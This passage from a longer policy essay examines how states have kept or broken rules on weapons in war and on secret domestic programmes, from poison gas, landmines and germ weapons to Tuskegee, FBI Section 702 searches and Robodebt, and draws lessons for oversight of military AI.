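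Most science fiction viewers cannot order a study from the Joint Chiefs, but they can influence government by voting. Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Tom Clancy Novels Shaped American Foreign Policy* (2018) discusses a theory by the political scientists J. Furman Daniel and Paul Musgrave that audiences form "synthetic experiences" from fiction, which mix with their factual knowledge and can crowd it out. On this theory, a *Caprica* viewer might remember the ministry's contract much as they would remember a news report.

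Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter, political scientists at the University of Massachusetts, describe in Good Authority an experiment on whether science fiction affects opinions on autonomous weapons. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several with killer robots, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that they would have science fiction in mind when asked about the weapons. Young and Carpenter also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

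Neither the order of the questions nor the name had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and answering the film questions first strengthened this tendency only among the most devoted fans. Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words.

The experiment is good evidence that a brief reminder of killer robots doesn't change most people's minds. It is weaker evidence about the effect of watching such films for years, because Young and Carpenter could randomise the order of the questions but not how many films people had seen. Fans may differ from other people in ways that also affect their politics. People also absorb images of killer robots from memes, stock photographs and conversation, so someone who has never seen *The Terminator* may still have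 picked up its message. Later surveys have found that watching science fiction predicts attitudes to AI, but it is still hard to tell from them whether watching changes attitudes or fans already differ from other people.

Stories about bad governments may not make people trust governments less. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments on dystopian fiction. Participants became more willing to justify radical political action, including violence, but showed no loss of political trust.

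Public opinion on autonomous weapons can shift for reasons unrelated to films. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) found that support rises when a survey presents the weapons as more necessary. A government that feared falling behind a rival would probably present them that way.

None of these experiments tested ministers or generals. In *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter notes that scholars often assert a link between popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data. To help fill the gap, she interviewed leading campaigners against autonomous weapons and attended their events. If fiction affects policy through its fans, Young and Carpenter's results suggest that it increases demand for safety rules. A popular series about a reckless ministry could then make the outcome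 it depicts slightly less likely.

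## How states have treated rules on weapons in war

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German soldiers released more than 150 tonnes of chlorine from thousands of cylinders, and the wind carried it into the French trenches. Sixteen years earlier, Germany had joined other states in promising not to fire gas shells. This history gives a sceptic better evidence than *Caprica*, which is fiction.

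But starting from Ypres means choosing a case in which a rule failed. It is fairer to choose the rules first and then find out what became of them. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro (1997) did this in *Which norms matter?* with three rules, on submarines, bombing and gas, that the same governments had when they entered the Second World War. He thought scholars of international rules had been making the opposite mistake by mostly studying rules that had worked.

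### Three rules in the Second World War

The submarine rule was precise. A 1936 protocol barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship until they had put its passengers and crew somewhere safe, unless the ship refused to stop or fought back. More than forty states accepted this, including Germany. To obey, a submarine usually had to give up its main protection by surfacing beside a ship that might carry a gun.

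On 3 September 1939, the day Britain entered the war, a German submarine torpedoed the liner *Athenia* without warning and killed more than a hundred people. The captain had orders to follow the rule and seems to have mistaken the liner for an armed ship. Over the following months Germany lifted its restrictions a few at a time. Britain armed its merchant ships and told them to ram submarines, so the German navy could argue that they were no longer civilian. By August 1940 Germany allowed its submarines to sink almost any ship around Britain on sight.

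The United States abandoned the submarine rule within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, when it ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. After the war, the judges at Nuremberg convicted the German admiral Karl Dönitz but declined to base his sentence on breaches of the rule, partly because the British and American navies had done much the same.

No treaty dealt with bombing from aircraft. Lawyers had drafted one in 1923, but governments never adopted it. Restraint in September 1939 rested on older law about bombarding undefended towns, and on assurances that Britain, France and Germany gave President Roosevelt. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, yet Britain and Germany spared each other's cities for a while. This restraint collapsed in several steps. In May 1940, the day after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam, the British cabinet allowed its air force to attack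 industry in the Ruhr, where factories stood among houses. In August, German aircraft bombed London by accident. By February 1942, British bomber crews had orders to aim at the morale of German civilians.

The ban on gas largely held between the main European enemies, even though they had large stocks and expected to need them. Distaste for gas cannot explain this, since the German government was murdering Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers during the same years.

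### Poison gas from 1899 to Syria

Germany's promise at the 1899 Hague conference covered only projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gas. Germany could therefore argue that the attack at Ypres was legal because nobody had fired a projectile, although another Hague rule forbade poison in general. Five months after Ypres, Britain released chlorine at Loos, and some of it drifted back over British soldiers. By common estimates, gas had killed about 90,000 people by 1918.

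The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned any use of poison gas or germ weapons in war. It left states free to make and store them, and many joined while reserving the right to use gas if an enemy used it first.

Italy had already ratified the protocol when its aircraft began dropping mustard gas on Ethiopia in December 1935. Ethiopia had also joined, so the protocol applied to their war. The League of Nations had imposed sanctions on Italy over the invasion, but it left out oil and lifted the sanctions the following summer. Japan used gas repeatedly in China from 1937. It had signed the protocol but not ratified it, so it was not legally bound by it.

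Both sides in Europe prepared for gas warfare. Britain issued masks to its civilians, and in June 1940 the head of the British Army proposed using gas on German troops if they landed on English beaches, despite Britain's promise not to use it first. Churchill supported the preparations, but the Germans never landed. In 1944 he asked his military planners to study gas attacks on German cities, and they advised against them. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but an expert told Hitler that the Allies probably had them too.

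Even a serious accident did not start a gas war. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship at the Italian port of Bari, without knowing that it carried mustard gas bombs. The gas injured hundreds of people. The Allies had brought the bombs in case Germany used gas first, and they kept the accident quiet.

Iraq, which had joined the Geneva Protocol in 1931, used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. In 1984, United Nations experts confirmed the use of chemical weapons, but Iraq kept using them until the war ended four years later. Governments that wanted Iran to lose had little interest in punishing Iraq.

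The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, went further than the protocol by banning possession and requiring inspections. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* calls it "extremely effective" and credits it with almost eliminating chemical weapons. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed that states had destroyed all their declared stocks.

Syria is the main reason to qualify that praise. It had not joined the convention when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013. Under threat of American air strikes, the Syrian government joined and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its forces used sarin again in 2017 and chlorine in 2018. The convention removed most of Syria's arsenal but did not stop the government from using what it had kept or could easily make.

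### Culture, deterrence and usefulness

Legro explains the three wartime outcomes by military culture, meaning a service's settled beliefs about how to win wars. These beliefs shape what a service buys and practises long before a war. A service presses its government to use weapons that fit its way of fighting and shows little interest in those that don't, whatever the treaty requires.

German submarine officers expected to defeat Britain by cutting off its imports. The British navy relied mainly on battleships and gave its submarines a minor role. Britain's air force had justified being a separate service by claiming that bombers could win a war, while Germany's trained mainly to support the army. Gas did not fit well into either army's plans. German officers planned fast attacks, and a chemical that lingered on the ground would have slowed their own troops.

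Two rival explanations are that states keep a rule because they fear retaliation (deterrence) or because the weapon would not help them much (usefulness).

| Rule | What happened | Military culture | Fear of retaliation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on submarine attacks | Collapsed within a year | German submarine officers favoured attacks on trade | Modest, since Germany relied less on shipping | High in a long war, lower in 1939 |
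| Limits on bombing cities | Eroded from 1940 to 1942 | Central to Britain's air force | High on both sides | Uncertain, but Britain had few other ways to hit Germany |
| Ban on gas | Largely held | Foreign to both armies | High on both sides | Low for an army on the move |

Bombing is the hardest case for deterrence to explain. British officials had expected German bombers to kill civilians in enormous numbers, which should have made them very careful about starting an exchange, but Britain escalated anyway. Fear of retaliation also applied to gas, so it cannot alone explain why the rule on gas held and the rule on bombing failed.

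The longer history of gas fits the deterrence explanation much better. Italy, Japan, Iraq and Syria all used gas mainly on people who could not retaliate with it, and Japan did not use it on any significant scale against American forces, who could. Germany had nerve agents in 1945 but did not use them even as it faced total defeat, at a time when Allied bombers could have dropped gas on any German city.

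A weapon's usefulness could explain all three wartime outcomes, but this explanation is hard to test because officers judge usefulness partly by how they already prefer to fight. In 1939 Germany had 57 submarines, about half of them too small for the Atlantic, and sinking ships on sight risked bringing the United States into the war, as it had in 1917. A detached planner might have kept the rule against this until the fleet was larger, but the navy pressed to lift it at once, which is good evidence for Legro's argument.

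However, his sample covers only three rules and a few military services, and a historian who knows what each service did may describe its culture to fit. The British plan to use gas on the beaches also suggests that an army that disliked gas would have used it in an emergency. Culture probably explains which rules a service tries to escape, and governments probably stop it in some cases because they fear retaliation.

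If Legro is right, what armies do before a war will affect whether a rule on military AI succeeds. A force that has trained and equipped brigades around drones that find their own targets will press its government to keep using them. A rule has a better chance while armies still rely little on such drones. If deterrence matters more than these preparations, a rule might protect strong states from each other's autonomous weapons but do little to protect a weak state or a rebel movement.

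### The Soviet germ-weapons programme

Anyone near a gas attack knows it has happened, but a state can develop a banned weapon without outsiders noticing, as the Soviet Union did for about two decades.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but did not provide for inspections. A state that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped to negotiate the convention, signed it, and then enlarged its secret weapons programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise, did much of the work. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

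In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

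The United States complied with the same convention, even though it had no inspections. President Nixon had ended the American germ weapons programme in 1969, before the treaty, largely because his advisers thought the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Without verification, the convention therefore constrained a state that had already lost interest in the weapons and gave the Soviet Union an opportunity to cheat.

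Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the ban on germ weapons. In 2001 the US government rejected their draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial and defence secrets, the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. Military AI is hard to inspect for much the same reasons.

### Blinding lasers and landmines

In October 1995 states agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company had already displayed one at an arms fair, and the US Army had been developing a portable laser that could damage eyes. The Pentagon cancelled the US project shortly before the agreement. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch had campaigned for the ban. States negotiated it within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they now discuss autonomous weapons. No army is known to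 have used blinding lasers on a large scale since.

The ban on blinding lasers required little sacrifice. Armies kept the lasers they relied on to measure distances and guide bombs, along with those that dazzle people temporarily. Accidentally blinding a soldier with a permitted laser does not break the rule. The ban shows that states can give up a weapon early, when few officers have built careers or plans around it, but it is weak evidence of how they would treat a weapon their armies already depend on.

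Landmines were such a weapon, and most of the world gave them up anyway. The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans the use, production, storage and transfer of mines that a person sets off by stepping on or near them. It had 166 parties before the recent withdrawals (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). The United States never joined, but for decades it acted much like a party. It produced no new mines of this type, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

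Several parties to the Ottawa Convention moved to leave it after their security worsened. In March 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended withdrawing to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice" (JURIST, *Poland, Baltic states recommend withdrawing from Ottawa Convention over security concerns*, 2025). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, and MAG, a charity that clears mines, expected Poland to follow on 20 February 2026. Finland's withdrawal has also taken effect, and Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted* cites plans to train Finnish conscripts to use the mines from 2026. Russia never joined the treaty, so the departing states had accepted a limit that did not bind their likely enemy.

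The treaty lets a state that is not at war withdraw after six months' notice, so none of the five broke it by leaving. Ukraine was at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead. The other parties replied that the treaty does not allow this. President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 as a limited exception to American policy, and in December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the restrictions on where American forces could use them. He could do this by memo because the United States had never made the restrictions binding.

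Mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which lists new use and production among the causes. That figure does not measure breaches of the treaty. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar's civil war and to Syria. Explosives left from earlier wars also keep killing people for decades. Clearance teams destroyed 115,000 mines in 2025, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026).

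Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which left the mine ban treaty, made up about 3 per cent of its members. But all five border Russia, so they had more use for mines than most of the members that stayed. Norway also borders Russia and decided in 2025 to remain, so the threat did not force states to leave. Still, the states most likely to leave were those for which giving up mines had become a greater military risk.

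### What the statistics measure

Cases like these can support almost any conclusion, depending on which ones a writer picks. Several political scientists have tried to count instead.

*The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow, 2009) covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Morrow split each war into pairs of enemies and graded each side's conduct towards the other on nine issues, such as prisoners, civilians, ceasefires and gas. One case is France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. His team searched histories and news reports, scored how serious and frequent the violations were, and sorted the cases into four levels.

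| Level of compliance | What it means | Share of 947 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No reported violations | 41% |
| High | Minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 32% |
| Low | Frequent major violations, though the side did not ignore the rule | 21% |
| None | Major violations on a massive scale | 6% |

Almost three quarters of cases could be counted as good compliance, but the "high" compliance category includes some major violations. A side could murder a few groups of prisoners and still fall into it.

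States complied best with the rules on gas and worst with the rules on treatment of civilians. The subject of a rule affected compliance more than almost anything else Morrow examined. He attributes this to who is able to break each rule. A soldier cannot use gas unless commanders hand it out, but any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian. When individuals can commit violations on their own, the enemy has trouble telling whether a violation was a soldier's crime or the state's policy, and retaliation can spread.

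A rule that a drone must wait for approval resembles the ban on gas if only headquarters can alter the drone's software. If crews in the field can switch off the requirement, the rule resembles the protection of civilians, and even a government that wanted to keep it might fail to.

Morrow also found that enemies tended to behave alike. In more than 90 per cent of cases the two sides' compliance differed by no more than one level. In most cases where one side behaved well while its enemy committed major violations on a massive scale, the well-behaved side had little means of retaliating. Only seven of these cases involved a conscious decision to hold back, and all seven concerned wounded soldiers. A government that promised to keep a rule on autonomous weapons whatever its enemy did would be promising a kind of restraint that has been very rare.

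The effect of ratifying a treaty is less clear. A simple comparison showed almost no difference in compliance between states that had ratified a treaty and states that had not. After allowing for other factors, Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, concluded that democracies that ratify are more likely to comply, but that ratification makes no difference to other states' behaviour. Morrow also concluded that both sides respond more strongly to violations when both have ratified.

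One of his results supports treaties less strongly than it seems to, because it partly compares bombing with gas. On issues where individual soldiers have little chance to commit violations, both sides complied fully in 57 per cent of cases when both had ratified, and in 37 per cent when neither had. Bombing is one of those issues, and no state has ever ratified a treaty on it, so every bombing case falls into the group where neither side had ratified.

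In *Covenants Without the Sword*, Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006) estimated how many enemy civilians each side killed on purpose in all wars between states from 1900 to 2003, and tested whether states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions killed fewer. They found no evidence that signatories killed fewer, even among democracies or when both sides had signed. States killed more civilians in long wars, in wars of attrition or against guerrillas, and when they were fighting to expand, which suggests that they killed civilians when they thought it would help them win.

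This is evidence against the view that signing a convention restrains an army, but it doesn't quite prove that the conventions do nothing. Most states in the data had joined, so there are few non-members to compare them with, and a convention that changed what everyone considered acceptable would improve the conduct of non-members too. The study also concerns civilians, the issue on which Morrow found the worst compliance.

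*Third-Party Actors and the Intentional Targeting of Civilians in War*, another study of the same period, finds that states kill fewer civilians when more of their allies and trading partners have ratified treaties against it. The treaties may restrain a state because it risks punishment from those partners, but Iraq's partners in the 1980s preferred to ignore what it did.

In the broadest study, published in 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues synthesized earlier research to examine whether treaties of every kind achieve their aims. The team went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that had measured a treaty's effects, Hoffman writes for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically, his co-author Mathieu Poirier explains in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had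 their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction.

Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* found that, outside trade and finance, the one feature that seemed to help was a provision for penalties, such as fines or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This need not contradict the view that verification is the key to arms control. In the two-state game, detection protected a rule only because the rival would respond to a breach. In arms control that response usually comes from another army and isn't written into the treaty, so a study that compares treaties by their clauses would miss it. The finding is easy to believe in cases where a violation is reported but nobody intends to punish it.

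The Chemical Weapons Convention may have worked well even if security treaties show no clear effect on average. And since governments choose which treaties to join, a bad outcome after joining may have other causes. Poirier mentions that the UN convention on children's rights was associated with more child labour, but few people would conclude that the convention caused the increase.

### Famous breaches and easy treaties

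Selection effects distort both the sceptics' list of scandals and the optimists' high rates of compliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule applies on 100 occasions. On 70 of them, nobody has any reason to break it. On the other 30, breaking it would bring a real advantage, and states do so 10 times. Nine of the 10 breaches become famous because victims, journalists and historians write about them. Only four or five of the 90 occasions when states keep the rule get similar attention.

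States broke the rules in about two thirds of the famous cases, but on only 10 per cent of all occasions. When breaking a rule was tempting, they broke it one third of the time. This last rate is the relevant one for predicting how states would treat rules on military AI, because a rule that slowed an army down would often be tempting to break.

Morrow's data on gas can include cases where compliance was easy. He assumed that any state could have made gas if it wanted to, and because other researchers had investigated accusations of gas use so thoroughly, he recorded full compliance whenever their work mentioned none. By this method, El Salvador and Honduras, which fought for about four days in 1969, would both count as having fully obeyed the ban, even if neither had ever thought of using gas. The method is reasonable for measuring behaviour, but it is little help in judging restraint. Downs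 and colleagues raised a similar objection about shallow treaties.

States choose which treaties to join. The New Rambler's *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's later book, says that ratification helps other states judge whether a country is likely to comply. If so, some of the states that ratify and then behave well would have behaved well without the treaty. Governments also tend not to write rules for the weapons they value most. The 1923 draft rules on bombing never became a treaty, so a count of broken treaties leaves them out. Yet they may be the closest parallel to rules for AI, because they covered a new weapon that air forces expected to win with.

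Secrecy, by contrast, makes states look more compliant than they were. Until the scientist's defection and Yeltsin's admission, a careful researcher would have had trouble proving that the Soviet Union was violating the germ-weapons ban, and might have listed it among the states that complied. As Morrow acknowledges, people who commit atrocities also try to hide them, so the record understates the violations in some wars, and nobody knows how many breaches remain undiscovered.

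Legro's comparison avoids several of these problems because it covers two rules that failed and one that held, in a war where states were strongly tempted to break all three. Two failures out of three is a poor record, but three cases are far too few to estimate a failure rate, and fear of retaliation supported the rule that held.

Nearly all the counts of compliance leave out withdrawals. A researcher who scores only violations would record that Estonia complied with the landmine ban throughout its membership, but would omit its withdrawal.

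## How governments have broken their own rules in secret at home

Armies kept some of the rules of war partly because they feared how an enemy would respond. A government that experiments on its own soldiers or searches its own citizens' messages has no such enemy to fear. Whether it keeps its rules depends on how willing officials are to obey them and on who can find out when they don't.

### The Wilson memorandum

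On 26 February 1953 Charles Wilson, the US Secretary of Defense, adopted the Nuremberg Code for military research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. American judges had written the code in 1947, when they convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on prisoners. Its first principle is that people must consent freely to an experiment and know enough about it to make a real choice. Wilson's memorandum repeated the code almost word for word. It also required people to consent in writing in front of a witness, and the head of the army, navy or air force to approve the research.

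The memorandum closely resembles a voluntary safety rule for military AI, because a defence ministry adopted it for its own staff and nobody outside could enforce it. But Wilson's office classified it Top Secret. According to the copy list on the *Wilson Memorandum*, only the three service secretaries, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a research board received it. The memorandum also authorised the services to experiment on people within its limits.

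Some Pentagon advisers had not wanted any written policy. One medical committee argued that researchers already followed an unwritten code and that writing it down would draw unnecessary attention to the legal questions.

Most of what we know about what happened to the memorandum comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. President Clinton appointed the committee in 1994, after a New Mexico newspaper identified people government doctors had injected with plutonium in the 1940s. In its 1995 report, the committee counted nearly 4,000 government-sponsored radiation experiments on people between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracers that probably did no physical harm.

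The committee found that the memorandum had spread unevenly. The Army passed the rule down within months, and in 1954 it gave some university contractors a nonbinding version. When the Army later tried to write the principles into a contract with Harvard's medical school, professors objected, and the Army agreed to treat them as guidelines. The committee found little evidence that the memorandum reached the people who ran experiments at atomic bomb tests, such as studies of how long the flash would blind a pilot.

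In one of the worst cases, doctors at the University of Cincinnati irradiated all or large parts of the bodies of about 90 cancer patients between 1960 and 1971. The Pentagon helped pay for this work because it wanted to know how radiation would affect soldiers. The doctors did not use a written consent form until 1965, twelve years after Wilson had required one. They also avoided warning patients about nausea and vomiting, because a warning might have influenced the symptoms they were measuring. Wilson's memorandum arguably did not cover sick patients or outside contractors.

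The Army also broke the rule with its own soldiers. In 1958 a sergeant named James Stanley volunteered to test equipment designed to protect against chemical weapons, and researchers secretly gave him LSD. He found out in 1975, when the Army wrote to ask him to take part in a follow-up study. In 1987 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that he could not sue for damages, because the injury arose from his military service.

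Secrecy made the rule much easier to break. A soldier could not appeal to a rule he had never heard of, and the researcher in charge might not have heard of it either. The experiments were often also secret. Notes in the Department of Energy's *Roadmap to the Project* describe officials deciding in 1947 which human experiments to classify. A Colonel Cooney thought only experiments in which researchers deliberately put material into someone's body needed to be secret. Under that policy, outsiders were least likely to hear about the experiments for which consent mattered most.

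### Tuskegee and the Church Committee

From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service observed untreated syphilis in Black men near Tuskegee, Alabama. The study enrolled 399 men with the disease and 201 without it. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure in the 1940s. In 1966 the service began to require the institutions it funded to review the ethics of their research on people, but it let its own study continue. Peter Buxtun, an employee, complained internally for years and then gave the story to a journalist. The study ended within months of the first news report in July 1972. Two years later Congress passed a law that led to review boards for research on people.

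The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry chaired by Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters in the United States between 1953 and 1973, although opening other people's mail was a crime and the agency's founding law denied it any internal security role. It also found that the FBI had carried out more than 2,000 operations to disrupt domestic political groups, as part of a programme called COINTELPRO. FBI agents sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an invitation to kill himself.

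William Sullivan, a former head of domestic intelligence at the FBI, told the committee that in ten years on a board of senior intelligence officials he had never heard anyone, himself included, ask whether a course of action was lawful. Congress had also asked very little, and the breaches became public in other ways. In 1971 burglars stole files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and mailed them to newspapers. In December 1974 The New York Times reported that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home.

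The reforms that followed let people outside the agencies see what they were doing. Both houses of Congress set up permanent intelligence committees. President Ford ordered intelligence agencies not to test drugs on anyone without written, witnessed consent. Wilson had adopted much the same rule 23 years earlier, but Ford published his. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which created a special court. The government must generally show this court probable cause that its surveillance target is a foreign power or an agent of one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026).

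After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some Americans' international communications without approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The New York Times revealed this four years later. In 2008 Congress responded by relaxing the law to permit much of what the agency had been doing, but under the court's supervision.

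### FBI searches under Section 702

The best figures on whether an agency obeys its rules come from a part of the 2008 law called Section 702. It let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The data also includes messages that Americans send to those foreigners. The FBI may search the data for an American's name only if it has specific facts suggesting the search will turn up foreign intelligence. Until 2024, it could also search for evidence of a crime.

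For several years, Justice Department reviewers found no serious problems with the FBI's searches. From about 2016 they reported more and more improper ones, and in 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice violated the law and the Constitution. Large-scale violations continued for about three more years. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) describes searches for information about people arrested during the 2020 protests, more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress.

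Lawfare's *FISA Court’s Section 702 Opinion and Memo, Explained* gives a total of up to 278,000 improper searches. This number is hard to turn into a rate because accounts of the abuses differ. The Record's *FBI misused controversial surveillance tool to investigate Jan. 6 protesters* dates roughly 300,000 abuses to 2020 and early 2021, while the digital-rights group EFF writes of improper access over "years" to a database that also held other surveillance data. Audits are a better guide to the rate, although they did not all cover the same kinds of search.

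| Source of the figure | Share of searches that broke the rules |
|---|---|
| FBI audit before its reforms of 2021 and 2022 | About 18% |
| FBI audit after those reforms | 4% |
| Justice Department review, April 2024 to April 2025 | 1.4% (127 of 9,089) |
| Government figure from March 2026 | 1.1% |

The first two figures come from an FBI announcement carried by HSToday, which described 96 per cent compliance as a "14% improvement". The 18 per cent figure is based on reading this as 14 percentage points. The last figure is from *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026). The two most recent figures cover only searches that the FBI had labelled as about Americans.

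The remaining violations also became less serious. Of the 127 in the Justice Department's review, 68 failed the legal standard for a search, and 37 of those were typing errors. The FBI lacked enough facts to justify the search in only 18. Most of the others lacked a lawyer's approval.

Much of the improvement came from changing the software. FBI systems used to search Section 702 data automatically unless the user opted out, so employees sometimes searched it without realising. In 2021 the FBI reversed this default, so users had to opt in. It also began requiring a lawyer's approval for batches of 100 or more searches, because one bad decision about a batch could produce thousands of violations. In 2024 Congress required approval for almost every search about an American, and required the Justice Department to audit each one afterwards.

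The FBI's searches about Americans also fell, from about 3 million in the year to November 2021, most of them for a single hacking investigation, to 119,383 a year later and 5,518 by 2024. Some officials told the inspector general that they feared the FBI was now missing threats. Employees joked about "FISA jail", meaning the loss of access that could follow a mistake. The safeguards may have discouraged some lawful searches as well as unlawful ones.

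The true rate may be higher than 1 per cent. The inspector general relied on the Justice Department's judgements instead of examining individual searches. In August 2024 the department's lawyers learned of a filter that let FBI staff pick out the communications of particular people without the system recording a search. The 1.4 per cent figure excludes these searches. The lawyers thought most of them had probably been proper, but could not check without a log. The lawyers have no direct access to the system and tend to discover such features while watching FBI employees use it.

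Oversight also weakened in 2025. The FBI moved its internal audit office, already short of more than a dozen staff, into another division, and the office's head resigned. According to a speech in the Congressional Record, "sensitive" searches, which concern people such as politicians, journalists and religious leaders, more than tripled that year. The increase does not prove that any of these searches broke the rules, but the speaker also accused the administration of refusing to release the surveillance court's latest ruling, which had found "deficiencies". CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) found that supporters and critics of Section 702 disagreed about what the numbers since 2024 meant.

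Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, but court orders already in force let the agencies keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reported in November that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew the law before the new Congress met. Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates opposed renewing it without major reforms, and have long wanted to require the FBI to get a warrant. Shortly before the law lapsed, two Senate committee chairmen had asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. Such an order would base the surveillance on the president's own authority, as Bush did in 2001.

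### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how a government can automate a breach of its own law, though it used simple arithmetic rather than AI. The scheme began in 2015 and looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Australian law based welfare payments on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

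Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits while earning nothing. Their income over the year averaged A$1,000 a fortnight. The system would count that average as undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, and the government would demand repayment unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

The Royal Commission into the scheme, which reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging of this kind did not fit the law. An early briefing told the minister that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal that reached the cabinet said none was needed. In 2018 an outside law firm sent the department draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

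The scheme was public, unlike the Wilson memorandum, and its victims knew about it because they received the demands. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, and the department did not appeal them or change the scheme. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, officials misled his office about the legal position.

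The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court. It had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had to refund what it had collected. The Royal Commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

### Binding rules and outside checks

| Case | The rule | Who could see the breach | How it came out | What changed |
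|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military experiments | A secret directive | Researchers and their superiors | The press, an Army letter and a presidential committee | Compensation for some victims and stricter consent rules |
| Tuskegee | A research policy that the service did not apply to itself | Doctors | An employee told a journalist | The study ended and Congress passed a research law |
| CIA and FBI programmes | Binding laws | Agency staff and a few senior officials | Burglars, journalists and a Senate inquiry | FISA and permanent oversight committees |
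| Section 702 searches | A binding law | Justice Department reviewers and a court | Reports to the court, which the government later declassified | New software, approvals and audits |
| Robodebt | A binding law | Victims, tribunal members and government lawyers | A court case and a Royal Commission | Refunds and the end of the scheme |

Agencies broke rules even when the rules were legally binding. The CIA opened letters for twenty years, and each opening was a crime. The FBI is the most useful case because it involves one agency and largely the same rule. Violations were common in 2020 and much rarer in 2022, but the rule was binding in both years, so its legal status cannot explain the improvement.

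Outside checks better explain the FBI's reforms. Justice Department reviewers found the violations and had to report them to a court. The court could refuse to approve the FBI's procedures, and Congress could let the programme expire. The inspector general credits oversight with exposing the problems and bringing about the reforms. An inspector general has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the timing supports it, because the FBI made its main changes after orders from the court and Justice Department leaders.

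Checks worked when the people who saw a breach could also stop the whole programme, or reach somebody who could. Seeing the breach was not enough. Doctors published papers on the Tuskegee study in medical journals for decades, and few readers protested. Tribunal members understood what was wrong with Robodebt more than two years before it ended, but they could cancel only one debt at a time.

Binding law still matters because outsiders usually get this power from it. The surveillance court exists only because a statute created it, and the Federal Court could rule on Robodebt because Parliament had defined what counted as a debt. Wilson's memorandum gave nobody outside the Pentagon any power. A government that wanted its rules on military AI to last would therefore gain more from a law that let inspectors or judges see the systems than from one that only repeated the rules in stronger language.

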